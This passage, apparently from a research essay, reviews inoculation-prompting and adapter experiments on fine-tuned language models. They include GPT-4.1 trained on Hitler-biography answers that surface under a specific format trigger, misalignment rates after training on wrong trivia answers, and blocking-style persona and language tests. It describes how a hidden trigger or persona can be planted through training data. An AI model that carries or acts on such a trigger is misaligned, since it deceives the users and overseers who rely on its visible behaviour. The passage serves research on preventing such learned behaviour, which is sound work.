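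Restoring the training prompt gives more direct evidence that the model still learns the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. When a later question asked for that format, models trained without an added instruction gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time.

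The researchers trained ten other models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, seven of them named Hitler at most 1 percent of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100 percent in the nine models where the method had worked. Many replies named Hitler even when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". This opposite instruction shares most of its words with the original, so it could activate much of what the model had learned to associate with those words. Its effect is harder to explain if the original instruction had worked by making the behavior harmless.

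Training on answers that leave a smaller error also produces less of this hidden learning. In another trivia experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 either on wrong answers it had written under the instruction or on answers from Qwen3-32B. Its own answers should have left a smaller error. When the researchers restored the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. This difference is expected if learning depends on a shared error, but not if training only ties the behavior to a fixed prompt.

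### Replacing the instruction with an adapter

An instruction has both a meaning and a fixed wording, which makes the accounts hard to separate. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They trained this adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then froze it and left it attached while they trained a second adapter on data containing both the wanted and the unwanted trait. They then discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

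On average across nine setups, the basic version of this method suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting did, but preserved less of the wanted trait. The uncertainty was large. The method works without any sentence that could permit or explain the behavior, so this kind of protection can't require a change in meaning.

Because the first adapter is frozen, the last column of the two-weight table should apply. It predicts that an adapter with no relevant effect gives no protection. As predicted, a random adapter of the same size did no better than ordinary training. But an adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some protection, though less than one trained on the relevant trait. The last column doesn't predict that partial protection. Riché and colleagues suggest that the model may have tied what it learned to the adapter's presence.

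They also trained a model on French answers written in a cipher that shifted each letter, hoping it would learn French but not the cipher. No instruction could make the model use the cipher before training, and inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning it. With the adapters, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an ordinary French word in training. This is the clearest result in favor of credit sharing, because a fixed prompt was present in both cases and conditionalization alone should have protected the model even when the instruction could not produce the behavior.

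The adapters may still work differently from prompts. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compares inoculation prompting with a related method that adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity during training, and concludes that the two protect models through different mechanisms.

### How close is this to blocking?

All of this learning changes the model's weights, which stay fixed when it reads a list of meals in a prompt. The experiments therefore show that text in a prompt can compete for credit during training, but they do not show blocking within a single prompt. The blocking by description that Kelly and Ludvig found in people is a closer parallel to what a prompt might do without training.

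An experiment by Tan and colleagues comes close to Kamin's blocking design, but trains the model by updating its weights. They first taught a model to answer in German when the system message was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers alone, with either the Alice message or a neutral one. Training with the neutral message made the model answer in German even under the Bob message, whereas after training with the Alice message it still answered in Spanish under the Bob message, as if the Alice message had already accounted for the German answers.

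When the researchers skipped the first stage, the Alice message no longer gave this protection. A fixed prompt with the name therefore kept German from spreading only if the name already predicted German. A related experiment with Spanish and capital letters gave less consistent results. A name that predicted Spanish worked about as well as a direct instruction, but one that predicted capitals had a weaker effect.

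Skipping the first stage is also a weak control, much like Kamin's. It removes the training in which Bob spoke Spanish, so the control model never learned a tendency to speak Spanish that could persist through the second stage. A better control would first teach the model that Carol speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish, then use the same second stage with Alice. If German spread further to a neutral prompt when the first stage used Carol than when it used Alice, the earlier training on Alice would have blocked the general tendency to speak German.
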